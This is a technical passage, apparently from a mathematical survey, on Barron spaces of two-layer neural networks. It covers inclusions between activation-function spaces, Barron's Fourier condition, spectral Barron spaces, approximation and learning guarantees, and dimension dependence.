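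With φ(r) = 1 + r, the sine space does not lie in the ReLU space. On [−1, 1], the slope of sin(nx) changes by about 4n²/π in total. The ReLU norm of sin(nx) is at least this total change, while its sine norm is at most 1 + n. For n = 100, these bounds are about 12,700 and 101.

The same comparison applies to any Lipschitz activation function σ. The total variation of the slope of σ(nx) on [−1, 1] is n times that of σ′ on [−n, n]. If the space of σ lies in the ReLU space with constant C, the slope of σ(nx) has total variation at most C(1 + n), so σ′ has total variation at most 2C on [−n, n] for every n ≥ 1. Together with the Taylor argument, this shows that for φ(r) = 1 + r, the space of σ lies inside the ReLU space exactly when σ′ has finite total variation on the whole line.

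Neither the ReLU space nor the sine space contains the other. Lu and Zhang's sine network from the previous section is an explicit function outside the ReLU space. Its slope has no derivative at any point, while a function of bounded variation has one at almost every point. The slope is therefore not of bounded variation, so the network has infinite ReLU norm by the criterion of E and Wojtowytsch. In the other direction, every function in the sine space has a continuous slope, and the ReLU itself does not.

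Heeringa and colleagues rule out inclusions only by differences in smoothness. If an activation function is continuously differentiable, the functions in its space have no kinks, so the space cannot contain ReLU. The sigmoid and softplus, whose derivative is the sigmoid, also have different spaces, but smoothness does not separate them.

The sigmoid space lies in the softplus space, because

sigmoid(z) = −(1/2π) ∫ softplus(2z − 2t)·tanh(t)/cosh(t) dt, with t running over the whole line,

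and the criterion gives the constant 1 + 3/π ≈ 1.95. The reverse inclusion fails. As an earlier section showed, the functions softplus(nx)/n approach ReLU(x) while their softplus norms stay bounded. If the softplus space lay in the sigmoid space, their sigmoid norms would stay bounded too. A sigmoid neuron divided by 1 + r tends to zero as r grows, so a limit of functions with bounded sigmoid norm remains in the sigmoid space, as an earlier section explained for tanh. ReLU would then lie in the sigmoid space, which is impossible because it has a kink.

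This contradicts a proposition of Heeringa and colleagues, which states that the space of a continuously differentiable Lipschitz activation function ζ lies in the space of its derivative ζ′. Their proof instead addresses the opposite inclusion, that the space of ζ′ lies in the space of ζ. It approximates ζ′(z) by the difference quotient (ζ(z + h) − ζ(z))/h, and the bound on the quotient's norm grows like 2/h as h shrinks. The quotients converge at each point but need not converge in norm, so the limit can lie outside the space of ζ. That inclusion is also false in general. If ζ is a function whose slope is the hat, every function in the space of ζ has a continuous slope, but the hat does not, so the hat is in the space of ζ′ and not in the space of ζ.

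### Smooth relatives of ReLU

Softplus, GELU and Swish all give the same space. To build softplus from GELU neurons, let h be the second derivative of softplus, which is a smooth bump. The second derivative of GELU(ωz)/ω integrates to 1 and is concentrated near 0 when ω is large.

1. Average copies of GELU(ωz)/ω, shifted by t, with weights h(t). The second derivative of the result is close to h, and its cost is at most twice ∫|h(t)|(1 + |t|) dt, for every ω ≥ 1.
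2. Choose ω large enough that the error in the second derivative, measured by the same kind of integral, is at most half as large as h.
3. Repeat the construction on the error with a larger ω, and continue.

The terms' contributions to the norm shrink at least as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so their total is finite. The sum of the terms has the same second derivative as softplus. Both functions also tend to 0 as z → −∞, so they are equal. The same argument works between any two of the three activation functions.

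This common space lies strictly between the sigmoid space and the ReLU space, but whether it differs from the ReLU space depends on the definition. Nakhleh and Nowak define their spaces using the closed convex hull of the rescaled neurons σ(sz)/s for all s > 0, which includes limits of these neurons. As s grows, GELU(sz)/s approaches ReLU(z), so ReLU becomes one of the building blocks. They prove that GELU, Swish, Mish and softplus shifted to pass through 0 then give the same space as ReLU at every depth. The factor between the norms may grow with the number of layers L. Their bound on it grows linearly in L for the shifted softplus and like 1.516^L for GELU, where 1.516 is the total change of slope in the table above.

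For tanh, including limits adds no function with a kink, because tanh(sz)/s tends to zero as s grows and to the linear function z as s shrinks to zero.

### Pairs without a comparison

These papers do not settle how several pairs of spaces compare. Heeringa and colleagues place the tanh space inside the arctangent space but do not consider the reverse. They also do not compare the ReLU² space with the tanh space under φ(r) = 1 + r. The bound on tanh(nx) shows that the tanh space is not inside the ReLU² space. Smoothness does not rule out the ReLU² space being inside the tanh space, because functions in the ReLU² space have a Lipschitz slope.

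It is also unsettled there whether the sine space contains the tanh space when both have φ(r) = 1 + r. Lu and Zhang show that a space built from waves contains a sigmoid space, but only when the sigmoid space's norm function has the form exp(c·r^κ), which grows much faster than 1 + r.

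## How do these spaces relate to Barron's original Fourier condition?

The sine space lies inside the ReLU space with the norm function (1 + r)², but not with 1 + r. Sine spaces are modern versions of the class of functions that started this subject. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, wrote the target function as a combination of waves,

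f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

The frequency ω is a list of d numbers, and the Fourier transform f̂(ω) gives the strength and phase of the wave with that frequency. Barron's condition is that the integral

C_f = ∫ |ω||f̂(ω)| dω

is finite, where |ω| is the Euclidean length. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by its frequency, so C_f measures the total strength of the waves in the gradient of f. If f̂ is not integrable near ω = 0, Barron subtracts f(0) and uses e^(iω·x) − 1 in place of each wave.

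The theorem covers every sigmoidal activation function, meaning a bounded function that tends to 0 on the left and to 1 on the right. For inputs in a ball of radius r and any data distribution, some network of n such neurons plus a constant has mean squared error at most (2rC_f)²/n. The absolute values of its outer weights sum to at most 2rC_f. Barron also proves that if we fix n basis functions in advance and adjust only their coefficients, the worst squared error over the class shrinks no faster than n^(−2/d).

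The proof of the upper bound turns waves into steps.

1. For a real function, f(x) − f(0) is an integral of the waves cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ, weighted by |f̂(ω)|, where θ is the phase of f̂(ω).
2. Each wave varies only in the direction of ω, with slope at most |ω|. Across a ball of diameter 2r its total rise and fall is at most 2r|ω|, and step functions with total outer weight 2r|ω| reproduce it.
3. Integrating over ω gives f − f(0) as an infinite network of step functions with total variation at most 2rC_f.
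4. A sigmoid with very large inner weights is close to a step, so sigmoidal networks come as close as we like to the same function. Random sampling, as in Maurey's argument, then gives the error for n neurons.

The last step does not bound the inner weights. Barron shows separately that for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), inner weights of about √n·ln n are enough to keep the squared error of order 1/n. Some growth in these weights is unavoidable for certain targets. For example, Lu and Zhang's sine network from an earlier section has C_f = 1 but infinite ReLU norm, so it also lies outside the sigmoid space with φ(r) = 1 + r.

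### Spectral Barron spaces

Data usually cover a bounded region, and f̂ depends on the values of f everywhere. The spectral Barron norm of order s therefore takes the best extension f_e of f to the whole space:

inf ∫ (1 + |ω|)^s |f̂_e(ω)| dω.

From here on, |ω| is again the sum of the absolute values of ω's entries. The spectral Barron space of order s contains the functions for which this number is finite. On a bounded region, the functions that satisfy Barron's 1993 condition are the same as those in the space of order 1, because the low-frequency part of f is smooth and we can bring it smoothly to zero outside the region.

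The choice of extension matters even for f(x) = x on [−r, r]. Setting f to zero outside the interval creates two jumps, which make C_f infinite. Barron instead uses an extension whose slope falls from 1 to 0 over a length b on each side. As b grows, the integral of |ω||f̂_e(ω)| approaches 1. No extension gives less than 1, because the integral is an upper bound on the slope. Barron left open how to find the best extension in general.

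Raising the order makes the space smaller. *Functional analysis and partial differential equations in spectral Barron spaces* (2025) shows that the space of order t embeds into the space of order s whenever s ≤ t. The argument that limited the slopes of sine networks in an earlier section also shows that, for s between 0 and 1, functions of order s change by at most a constant times h^s over a distance h. This exponent is the best possible. *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) constructs a function that has finite norm exactly for orders s < α and satisfies the h^s bound exactly for s ≤ α. Spaces of low order therefore contain functions too rough for the ReLU space, where every function is Lipschitz.

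### Waves as neurons

We can read the Fourier formula as an infinitely wide network with activation function e^(2πiz), where the factor 2π only changes the units of frequency. The inner weights are the frequencies, the biases are zero, and f̂(w)dw is the parameter measure, which may now take complex values. Lu and Zhang prove that for s ≥ 1 the spectral Barron space of order s is the generalized Barron space for this activation function with φ(r) = (1 + r)^s.

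One direction follows directly from the Fourier formula. For any extension, the formula gives a representation for which the quantity minimized in the norm equals the spectral integral. The other direction starts from an arbitrary representing measure on (w, b).

1. The bias only rotates the phase, since e^(2πi(w·x+b)) = e^(2πib)·e^(2πiw·x). We absorb this factor into the measure and forget b, which cannot increase the cost.
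2. The resulting measure on frequencies may contain point masses, as it does for a single wave. Such a wave never decays, so it has no Fourier transform in the ordinary sense.
3. Multiply the function by a smooth cutoff that equals 1 on the domain and vanishes far away. This leaves f unchanged on the domain and smears each point mass over nearby frequencies, at the price of a constant factor that depends on the cutoff.

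If the cutoff falls to zero over a very long distance, its Fourier transform is concentrated almost entirely near frequency zero, and the factor can be made as close to 1 as we like. The two norms are therefore equal.

We can write the Fourier representation of a real function using cosines with a phase, and cos(z) = sin(z + π/2). The sine space with φ(r) = (1 + r)^s therefore contains the same functions as the spectral space of order s, and the norms agree up to a constant.

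### From waves to powers of ReLU

To compare spectral spaces with ReLU^m spaces, we need to build a wave out of ReLU^m neurons. Heeringa and colleagues and Lu and Zhang both do this with Taylor's formula for the exponential,

e^(iz) = Σ (iz)^k/k! + (i^(m+1)/m!) ∫ e^(it)(z − t)^m dt,

where k runs from 0 to m and t from 0 to z. Suppose that the coordinates of x lie between −1 and 1.

1. Put z = ω·x, so that |z| ≤ |ω|. The integral then becomes an integral over t from 0 to |ω| of the neurons ReLU^m(ω·x − t) and ReLU^m(−ω·x − t), whose outer weights have absolute value 1/m!.
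2. Each of these neurons has size |ω| + t and costs (|ω| + t)^m. Together they cost 2(2^(m+1) − 1)|ω|^(m+1)/(m + 1)!.
3. Each power z^k with k ≤ m is a combination of m + 1 shifted powers (z + c)^m, and every shifted power is a combination of two ReLU^m neurons. With shifts proportional to |ω|, this part costs at most a constant times (1 + |ω|)^m.
4. Multiply by f̂_e(ω), integrate over ω, and take the infimum over extensions. If f is real, keep only the real part of the measure.

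The spectral space of order m + 1 therefore embeds into the ReLU^m space. The embedding constant depends on m but not on the dimension, because every new neuron depends on x only through ω·x. Heeringa and colleagues instead collect the polynomial terms into the Taylor polynomial of f at the origin, then write that polynomial as a ReLU^m network.

For ReLU itself, m = 1 and the polynomial part is f(0) + ∇f(0)·x. Let γ(f) be the infimum of ∫|ω|²|f̂_e(ω)|dω over all extensions. On the unit cube, E and colleagues give the bound

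‖f‖ ≤ 2γ(f) + 2|∇f(0)| + 2|f(0)|.

The first term follows from the construction. When the coordinates of x lie between 0 and 1, ω·x ranges over an interval of length |ω|, so each wave needs ReLU neurons with total outer weight |ω|. Each neuron has size at most 2|ω|, so the outer weights multiplied by the sizes add up to at most 2|ω|².

### The Gaussian

The function f(x) = e^(−x²/2) has the Fourier transform e^(−ω²/2)/√(2π), which is the density of a standard normal variable. C_f is therefore that variable's mean absolute value, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and the integral of ω²|f̂(ω)| is its variance, 1. By Barron's theorem, some network of n sigmoidal neurons approximates f on [−1, 1] with a squared error of at most 2.55/n.

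For the Gaussian f and the ReLU norm on [0, 1], γ(f) ≤ 1, f(0) = 1 and f′(0) = 0, so the Fourier bound is 4. This is about twice the exact norm, which is 3/√e ≈ 1.82. Taylor's formula gives the upper bound on the norm, because it writes f as the network 1 + ∫σ(x − t)f″(t)dt, whose norm is at most 1 + ∫(1 + t)|f″(t)|dt = 3/√e. The lower bound comes from the quantity f(1) + f′(0) − 2f′(1), which equals 3/√e for the Gaussian. For a single neuron, the absolute value of this quantity never exceeds the neuron's contribution to the norm.

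Barron shows that the Gaussian e^(−|x|²/2) in d inputs, where |x| is the Euclidean length, has C_f at most √d. The second-order integral grows faster with d, partly because it measures ω by the sum of its coordinates' absolute values. It equals d + 2d(d − 1)/π, which is about 6,400 for d = 100.

### Functions that separate the two notions

A finite ReLU norm does not imply a finite second-order integral. The hat function consists of three neurons and has norm 6 on the whole line, but its Fourier transform is

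f̂(ω) = (1 − cos ω)/(πω²).

Multiplied by ω², this oscillates between 0 and 2/π forever, so the second-order integral is infinite. Even Barron's weaker condition fails, since |ω||f̂(ω)| averages 1/(π|ω|) at high frequencies and its integral diverges logarithmically. A different extension cannot help if the kink at 0 lies inside the domain, because Barron shows that functions with finite C_f are continuously differentiable. (The general smoothness theorem of Lu and Zhang gives only s bounded derivatives for order s, and so excludes the hat only from s = 2 on.)

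The integral converges for every order s < 1. The same holds for any ReLU neuron after a smooth cutoff, because the Fourier transform of a kink decays like 1/ω² in the direction of the neuron's weights. On a bounded domain, the ReLU space therefore lies inside the spectral space of every order s < 1, and it contains the spectral space of order 2.

Between these orders neither kind of space contains the other. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*, prove that the spectral space lies in the ReLU space only if its order is at least 2. An explicit function shows why:

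f(x) = Σ 4^(−i) sin(2^i x), with i = 1, 2, 3, ...

The function f(x) = Σ 2^(−2i) sin(2^i x) has a spectral norm of order s that is at most a constant times Σ 2^((s−2)i), which is finite for every s < 2. Its slope, Σ 2^(−i) cos(2^i x), is one of the functions Hardy proved have no derivative anywhere, so f has infinite ReLU norm for the same reason as the sine network of Lu and Zhang.

Over a fixed distance, a wave of frequency n rises and falls by a total proportional to n. Step functions only have to reproduce this rise and fall, so order 1 is enough for them. ReLU neurons have to reproduce the wave's changes in slope, which total about n². In general, ReLU^m neurons have to reproduce the changes in the m-th derivative, which grow like n^(m+1), so order m + 1 is necessary as well as sufficient.

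The spaces also treat products differently. The Fourier transform of fg is the convolution of f̂ and ĝ, and 1 + |ω| is at most (1 + |ω − η|)(1 + |η|) for all frequencies ω and η, so the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, in any dimension. Barron proves a similar rule for his class. The ReLU space has no such rule, because σ(x₁)σ(x₂) has infinite norm on the square [−1, 1]². The same product has finite spectral norm for every order below 1, because each factor does.

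| Function | Orders s with finite spectral norm | ReLU norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on [−1, 1] | all | finite |
| Hat on [−1, 1] | s < 1 | finite |
| Σ 4^(−i) sin(2^i x) on [−1, 1] | s < 2 | infinite |
| σ(x₁)σ(x₂) on [−1, 1]² | s < 1 | infinite |

### Two meanings of one name

Many papers use "Barron space" or "Barron function" for one of these notions without mentioning the other. E and colleagues mean functions that are integrals over ReLU neurons. Caragea and colleagues mean the space defined by the Fourier condition, which they call the classical or Fourier-analytic Barron space, and they call the other kind "infinite-width Barron spaces". They stress that only the infinite-width spaces depend on an activation function, and that the two kinds of space differ much more than the literature suggests.

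Later papers follow both conventions. *High-dimensional classification problems with Barron regular boundaries under margin conditions* (García and Petersen, 2025) notes that the term has several interpretations and uses the Fourier one. *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (Schneider, Ullrich and Vybíral, 2025) uses "Barron classes" for classes defined by Fourier conditions, including conditions of order between 0 and 1. A theorem about "Barron functions" can therefore be true in one paper and false in another. For example, Barron functions in the sense of Caragea and colleagues are all continuously differentiable, but the ReLU, which is not, is a Barron function in the sense of E and colleagues.

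García and Petersen also use a third set, the Barron approximation space, which they take from Caragea and colleagues. A function on the unit cube belongs to it if there is a constant C such that, for every N, some two-layer ReLU network of width N approximates the function to within C√(d/N) everywhere on the cube, with all weights and biases at most 7√C in absolute value. This set contains every function that meets Barron's 1993 condition on the cube, including those with infinite ReLU norm. Whenever a function's ReLU norm is infinite, the path norms of the networks approximating it must grow without limit as N increases.

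## What does a finite norm guarantee about finite networks and learning?

For ReLU, a function's Barron norm limits both how many neurons are needed to approximate it well and how much data is enough to learn it. The guarantees below are for ReLU unless stated otherwise. The inputs lie in the unit cube, so a neuron's output is never larger than |a|(|w| + |b|).

### Drawing neurons at random from the integral

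E and colleagues prove a direct approximation theorem. For every function f with finite norm and every width m, some network fₘ with m neurons has path norm at most 2‖f‖ and satisfies

average of |f(x) − fₘ(x)|² ≤ 3‖f‖²/m.

The squared error is averaged over the inputs, and the bound holds for every distribution of inputs. If f has norm 10 and m is 10,000, the average squared error is at most 0.03, so the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.17.

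The proof treats the integral as an average over random neurons.

1. Choose a probability measure π that represents f and whose neurons have a mean squared cost of at most (1 + ε)‖f‖². Such a measure exists because the p-versions of the norm are equal.
2. Draw m neurons independently from π and let fₘ be the average of their outputs. At each input x, the expected output of one neuron is f(x), so the expected value of fₘ(x) is f(x) too.
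3. The variance of an average of m independent draws is 1/m times the variance of one draw. A neuron's output is at most its cost, so the expected squared error is at most (1 + ε)‖f‖²/m at every x, and also on average over x.
4. The path norm of fₘ is the average cost of the neurons drawn, and its expected value is at most (1 + ε)‖f‖.
5. By Markov's inequality, the squared error reaches 3‖f‖²/m with probability at most (1 + ε)/3, and the path norm reaches 2‖f‖ with probability at most (1 + ε)/2. For ε < 1/5 these add up to less than 1, so some draw avoids both.

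The constants 3 and 2 come only from the last step. As an earlier section showed, some measure attains the norm of f, and we can choose it so that every neuron has path norm exactly ‖f‖. Every network drawn from that measure then has path norm ‖f‖, so we only need a draw whose error is at most the average. This improves the error bound to ‖f‖²/m, or 0.01 in the example.

For x² on [0, 1], which has norm 3, the improved bound on the average squared error is 9/m. The actual average is much smaller, about 0.22/m for evenly distributed inputs, so a typical error with ten neurons is 0.15. But the ten evenly spaced neurons in the first section are never off by more than 0.0025. Random sampling is simple and works in every dimension, but it uses more neurons than necessary when the input has few dimensions.

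### Limits of networks with bounded path norm

In the other direction, E and colleagues prove the inverse approximation theorem. If a sequence of networks of any widths, all with path norm at most Q, converges at every point of the cube to a continuous function f, then f has Barron norm at most Q.

The proof uses compactness to obtain a measure that represents the limit. If all the probability measures in a sequence are supported on the same closed, bounded set, Prokhorov's theorem gives a subsequence that converges weakly, meaning that the integral of every continuous function converges.

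The empirical measures of the networks need not be supported on a single bounded set, because the outer weights can be as large as mQ, as Wu (2021) points out in the lecture notes *The Barron space*. For example, suppose the first neuron is m·σ(x) and the other m − 1 neurons are zero. The average is σ(x) for every m, but the empirical measure puts mass 1/m on a neuron whose outer weight is m and the rest on the zero neuron. As m grows, the measure converges to a point mass at the zero neuron, which represents the zero function instead of σ(x).

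The proof avoids this by moving the outer weights into the masses.

1. Rescale and reweight each network's neurons as in the proof that the p-versions of the norm agree. Every neuron then has size 1 and outer weight A or −A, where A ≤ Q is the path norm, so all of them lie in one bounded set.
2. Take a weakly convergent subsequence of these measures, with limit ρ.
3. For a fixed x, the output a·σ(w·x + b) depends continuously on (a, w, b). The networks' values at x therefore converge to the integral against ρ, which must equal f(x).
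4. Every neuron that ρ uses costs at most Q, so the norm of f is at most Q.

A bound on a network's path norm also bounds its Lipschitz constant, so the networks in the direct theorem converge at every point of the region that the data cover, as the inverse theorem requires. Together, the two theorems show that a function has finite Barron norm exactly when networks with bounded path norm come arbitrarily close to it, and that its Barron norm is the smallest bound on the path norm that allows this. This is the main argument for using this norm rather than another.

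E and colleagues compare Barron spaces with Sobolev and Besov spaces, which measure smoothness. Roughly speaking, a function belongs to a Sobolev or Besov space if and only if piecewise polynomials approximate it at a certain rate. In high dimensions, E and colleagues regard m^(−1/2), the rate of random sampling, as the best one can hope for. The rate then no longer distinguishes good methods from bad ones, so they use the norm instead.

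The bound on the path norm is essential. The difference of two neurons

n·σ(x₁ − 1/2 + 1/n) − n·σ(x₁ − 1/2)

approaches a step at x₁ = 1/2, and for uniformly distributed inputs its mean squared error is 1/(3n). Two neurons are therefore enough for any accuracy, although the step has infinite norm. The path norm, 3n − 1, grows without limit. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, credit E and colleagues with showing that the Barron space is the largest class of functions that shallow networks learn efficiently. The inverse theorem does not go that far, because it covers only networks with bounded path norm.

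### Learning from a sample

A network trained on n data points may fit them well and still predict badly elsewhere. The risk is greatest when the class of available functions is so rich that it can fit pure noise. Rademacher complexity measures this directly. Attach a random sign ξᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each data point xᵢ. The complexity of a class of functions is the expected value of

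the largest (1/n) Σ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) over all f in the class.

A single function has complexity 0, and a class that contains every pattern of values ±1 on the data has complexity at least 1. For the functions with Barron norm at most Q, E and colleagues prove the upper bound

2Q√(2 ln(2d)/n).

With Q = 10, d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 0.065. Increasing d to 10,000 with Q fixed raises it only to 0.089.

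The proof reduces the whole ball to a single neuron, and then to a linear function.

1. Each f in the ball is an integral over neurons, so Σ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) is at most Q times the largest |Σ ξᵢ σ(w·xᵢ + b)| over neurons of size 1. However wide a network is, it matches the noise no better than the best single neuron scaled by Q.
2. Dropping the absolute value costs a factor of at most 2, because the signs are symmetric.
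3. ReLU never changes faster than its input. By a standard result, the contraction lemma, removing it cannot lower the expected maximum.
4. What remains is the largest value of Σ ξᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) with |w| + |b| ≤ 1. This is the largest absolute value among d + 1 random sums, one for each coordinate and one for the bias. Its expected value is at most √(2n ln(2d + 2)).

The proof thus gives 2d + 2 where the theorem has 2d, which makes almost no difference for large d.

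If the loss changes no faster than the prediction, then by a standard theorem, with high probability and for all functions in the ball at once, the average loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most twice the complexity plus a term of order 1/√n. In the example, twice the complexity is 0.13.

Wu combines this bound with the direct theorem. Suppose the target f takes values between −1 and 1, and the network minimises the mean squared training error plus λ/√n times its path norm, where λ is above a fixed constant. With its output clipped to [−1, 1], the network's squared error on new data is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

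‖f‖²/m + ‖f‖/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The direct theorem holds for every input distribution, so we can apply it to the training points. It provides a network with training error at most 3‖f‖²/m and path norm at most 2‖f‖. If training finds the minimiser of the penalised error, the trained network's penalised error is no larger than this network's, which limits both its training error and its path norm. The Rademacher bound then limits the gap between its training error and its error on new data. No term grows with the width m, so the guarantee also covers networks with far more neurons than data points.

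The n^(−1/2) rate can be improved slightly. Li, Liu and Shi bound the squared error of path-norm-penalised ReLU^s networks by a constant times n^(−(d+2s+1)/(2d+2s+1))·log n. They also prove that no method does better over the norm ball, up to the logarithm. For ReLU the exponent is −0.57 with 10 inputs and −0.51 with 100, so the gain is small in high dimensions. Li, Liu and Shi report that Liu, Dadi and Cevher's bound has a somewhat worse exponent but a milder dependence on the dimension.

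### What choosing the neurons gains over a fixed kernel

An earlier section described the Barron space as a union of kernel spaces, one for each fixed distribution π on neurons of size 1. The kernel

k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(w·x + b)·σ(w·x′ + b) dπ(w, b)

measures how similarly these neurons respond to two inputs, and the kernel norm of a function is the smallest possible root mean square of its outer weights. Wu adds that the Barron norm of f is the smallest of its kernel norms. No kernel norm is below the Barron norm, because a root mean square is at least as large as the mean absolute value. The measure whose neurons all cost ‖f‖ attains equality. A two-layer network therefore acts like a kernel method that picks its kernel to suit the target.

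A single neuron of size 1 illustrates the gain from fitting the distribution over neurons to the function. Its Barron norm is at most 1, but a fixed distribution that gives it probability p only guarantees a kernel norm of at most 1/√p. For a spread-out distribution, p is zero, so this gives no finite bound. Wu cites Yehudai and Shamir's result that approximating a single neuron with randomly drawn, fixed neurons takes exponentially many of them in d, but adds that the proof assumes the coefficients are not exponentially large.

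A counting argument shows that linear combinations of a fixed set of n functions cannot efficiently approximate every function in the Barron ball. This argument applies to kernel methods because, after training on n points, they predict with a linear combination of the n functions k(xᵢ, ·), which depend on the inputs but not on the target values.

1. Consider the waves cos(2πk·x), where k is a list of d nonnegative whole numbers with sum at most M. Under uniformly distributed inputs they are mutually orthogonal.
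2. Taylor's formula writes each wave as a ReLU network, and shows that its norm is at most 38M² for M ≥ 2, in any dimension.
3. For d = 100 and M = 100 there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such waves.
4. Combinations of n fixed functions form an n-dimensional space. Among 2n orthogonal waves, at least one keeps half or more of its mean square outside that space.

In this example, even 4 × 10⁵⁸ fixed functions leave a squared error of at least 1/4 on some wave. By the direct theorem, fewer than 10¹² neurons bring the squared error below 1/4 for each wave if we can choose them after seeing the wave. Wu's general statement, adapted from Barron's 1993 theorem, is that for any n fixed functions, some f with norm 1 is at least a constant times 1/(d²n^(2/d)) away from their span.

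### Rates faster than random sampling

The evenly spaced neurons for x² have an error of at most 1/(4m²), far below the m^(−1/2) of random sampling. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, find the best possible rate for ReLU^s. Networks with m neurons and bounded outer weights approximate every function in the norm ball with a root mean square error of order

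m^(−1/2 − (2s+1)/(2d)),

and no larger exponent is possible. With one input and ReLU this is m^(−2), the rate of the evenly spaced network.

The extra factor comes from replacing blind sampling with sampling that takes account of how similar neighbouring neurons are.

1. After rescaling, the neurons that matter on a bounded domain form a family with d parameters. Divide it into about m pieces, each of width h ≈ m^(−1/d).
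2. Moving the jump of a step neuron by h changes its output only on a strip of width about h, so the root mean square change is about √h. Each further power of ReLU makes the neuron smoother in its parameters by one order. In each piece, a few fixed neurons therefore reproduce all the others up to an error of order h^(s+1/2).
3. Only these small remainders need random sampling. This gives an error of order m^(−1/2)·h^(s+1/2), which is the rate above.

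The idea of dividing up the neurons goes back to Yuly Makovoz, who obtained an extra 1/(2d) in the exponent for certain sigmoidal activation functions. For ReLU, Bach obtained an extra 3/(2d) with a different, geometric argument. Siegel and Xu later showed that 3/(2d) is optimal and covered all other powers of ReLU.

They also show that combinations of n fixed basis functions reach only the rate n^(−(2s+1)/(2d)) on the same ball, so choosing the neurons to suit each function improves the rate by a factor of n^(−1/2). For ReLU, the table shows the factor by which the number of neurons or basis functions must grow to cut the error tenfold, if the error follows these rates exactly.

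| Inputs d | Random sampling | Best networks | Best fixed basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6 | 22 |
| 10 | 100 | 35 | 4.6 million |
| 100 | 100 | 87 | about 5 × 10⁶⁶ |

Li, Liu and Shi state that, for every whole number s, the faster rate holds for both the largest and the average error on the domain. They caution that the constants in these results may grow exponentially with the dimension, while random sampling has an explicit constant that does not depend on d. Even with equal constants, the faster rate lowers the error by only 13% at m = 10,000 and d = 100.

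They also prove rates for spaces between a kernel space and the Barron space, in which the neurons have a fixed uniform distribution and the outer weights have a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2. These rates are weaker than the Barron rate above, which already applies because every function in these spaces has finite Barron norm. With s = 1, d = 10 and p = 1.5, the Barron exponent is 0.65 and the new one is 0.48.

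### What changes for other activation functions

The direct theorem holds for every activation function. Lu and Zhang prove that for any norm function φ, a network of m neurons drawn from a measure representing f approximates f with root mean square error at most a constant times ‖f‖/√m. The network has the same φ-weighted norm as the measure. The proof divides each neuron by its value of φ and then samples as before. If φ controls k derivatives, the same rate holds for the errors in those derivatives.

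The faster rates are harder to get for tanh because tanh neurons of different sizes are not multiples of each other. Their parameters range over an unbounded space of dimension d + 1, which we cannot divide into finitely many small pieces. Lu and Zhang divide up only the neurons of size at most some R and sample the larger ones without dividing them. The improvement in the rate depends on how quickly the cost of the larger neurons falls as R grows. For a tanh network with finite cost under φ(r) = (1 + r)², neurons larger than R contribute at most order 1/R to its (1 + r)-cost. Their theorem then gives an exponent of about 0.55 for d = 10, compared with 0.65 for ReLU.

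If the norm counts only outer weights, tanh neurons can be arbitrarily steep, and the space behaves like the one for step functions. Siegel and Xu show that the best exponent for sigmoidal functions of bounded variation is then 1/2 + 1/(2d), which is 0.55 for d = 10.

The inverse theorem with φ(r) = 1 + r holds for tanh but fails for softplus, where the functions softplus(nx)/n from an earlier section give a counterexample.

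The tanh space embeds into the ReLU space, and a function with tanh norm at most Q has ReLU norm at most 3Q. The Rademacher bound therefore also holds for tanh, with an extra factor of 3.

### Does the norm hide the curse of dimensionality?

The curse of dimensionality is that the number of neurons or data points needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. The bounds so far may not escape it, because they contain ‖f‖, which may itself grow exponentially with d.

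For most functions the norm grows exponentially with the input dimension d, as the Rademacher bound shows. Suppose each of the n = 2^d corners xᵢ of the cube gets a random sign ξᵢ = ±1. If f(xᵢ) = ξᵢ at every corner, then (1/n) Σ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1. The expected maximum of this sum over functions of norm 1 is at most 2√(2 ln(2d + 2)/n), so the average norm needed to match the signs is at least 2^(d/2) / (2√(2 ln(2d + 2))). For d = 100 this lower bound is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, and the neuron count in the direct theorem then exceeds 10²⁸.

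Functions with enough structure have much smaller norms. If f depends on x only through k linear combinations of its coordinates, Wu notes that its norm depends on k and not on d. The Gaussian e^(−|x|²/2) from the previous section has a norm that grows at most like d². But for d = 100, the Fourier bound on its norm is about 12,800, and with that bound the direct theorem guarantees a squared error of 0.01 only for networks with at least 16 billion neurons. If the inputs are uniformly distributed on the cube, the Gaussian's mean square is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the zero network already achieves this error. The guarantee is so weak partly because it must hold for every input distribution, including those concentrated near the origin.

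Depth may help when a function's Barron norm is large. E and colleagues define a norm for residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to the output of the one before. If g maps the cube to [0, 1] and h is a function on [0, 1], their norm of h(g(x)) is at most (‖h‖ + 1)(‖g‖ + 1), where ‖h‖ and ‖g‖ are Barron norms. They apply this bound to functions h(g(x)) whose Fourier norm grows exponentially with d while ‖h‖ and ‖g‖ grow only polynomially, and conclude that residual networks approximate some functions better than two-layer networks do. The example does not establish this, because the Fourier norm is only an upper bound on the Barron norm, which may not grow exponentially.

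Another objection is that the dimension-free rate may not defy the curse of dimensionality. As a rule of thumb, approximating functions with r degrees of smoothness in d dimensions using m parameters gives an error of about m^(−r/d). An error of m^(−1/2) then suggests d/2 degrees of smoothness, which Barron functions do not have in the classical sense. Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, argues that they have another kind of smoothness. The paper defines new spaces by splitting functions into spherical harmonics, the analogues of sines and cosines on a sphere, and measuring derivatives along the radius. It proves that these spaces contain the functions that satisfy Barron's Fourier condition. On this view, the Barron space does not defy the curse, because its functions become smoother in the new sense as the dimension grows.

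The theorem concerns the Fourier kind of Barron space, but the idea also makes sense for integrals over ReLU neurons, because each neuron has a kink across one hyperplane and is smooth in the other d − 1 directions. The idea changes the explanation of the rate but not the error bounds.

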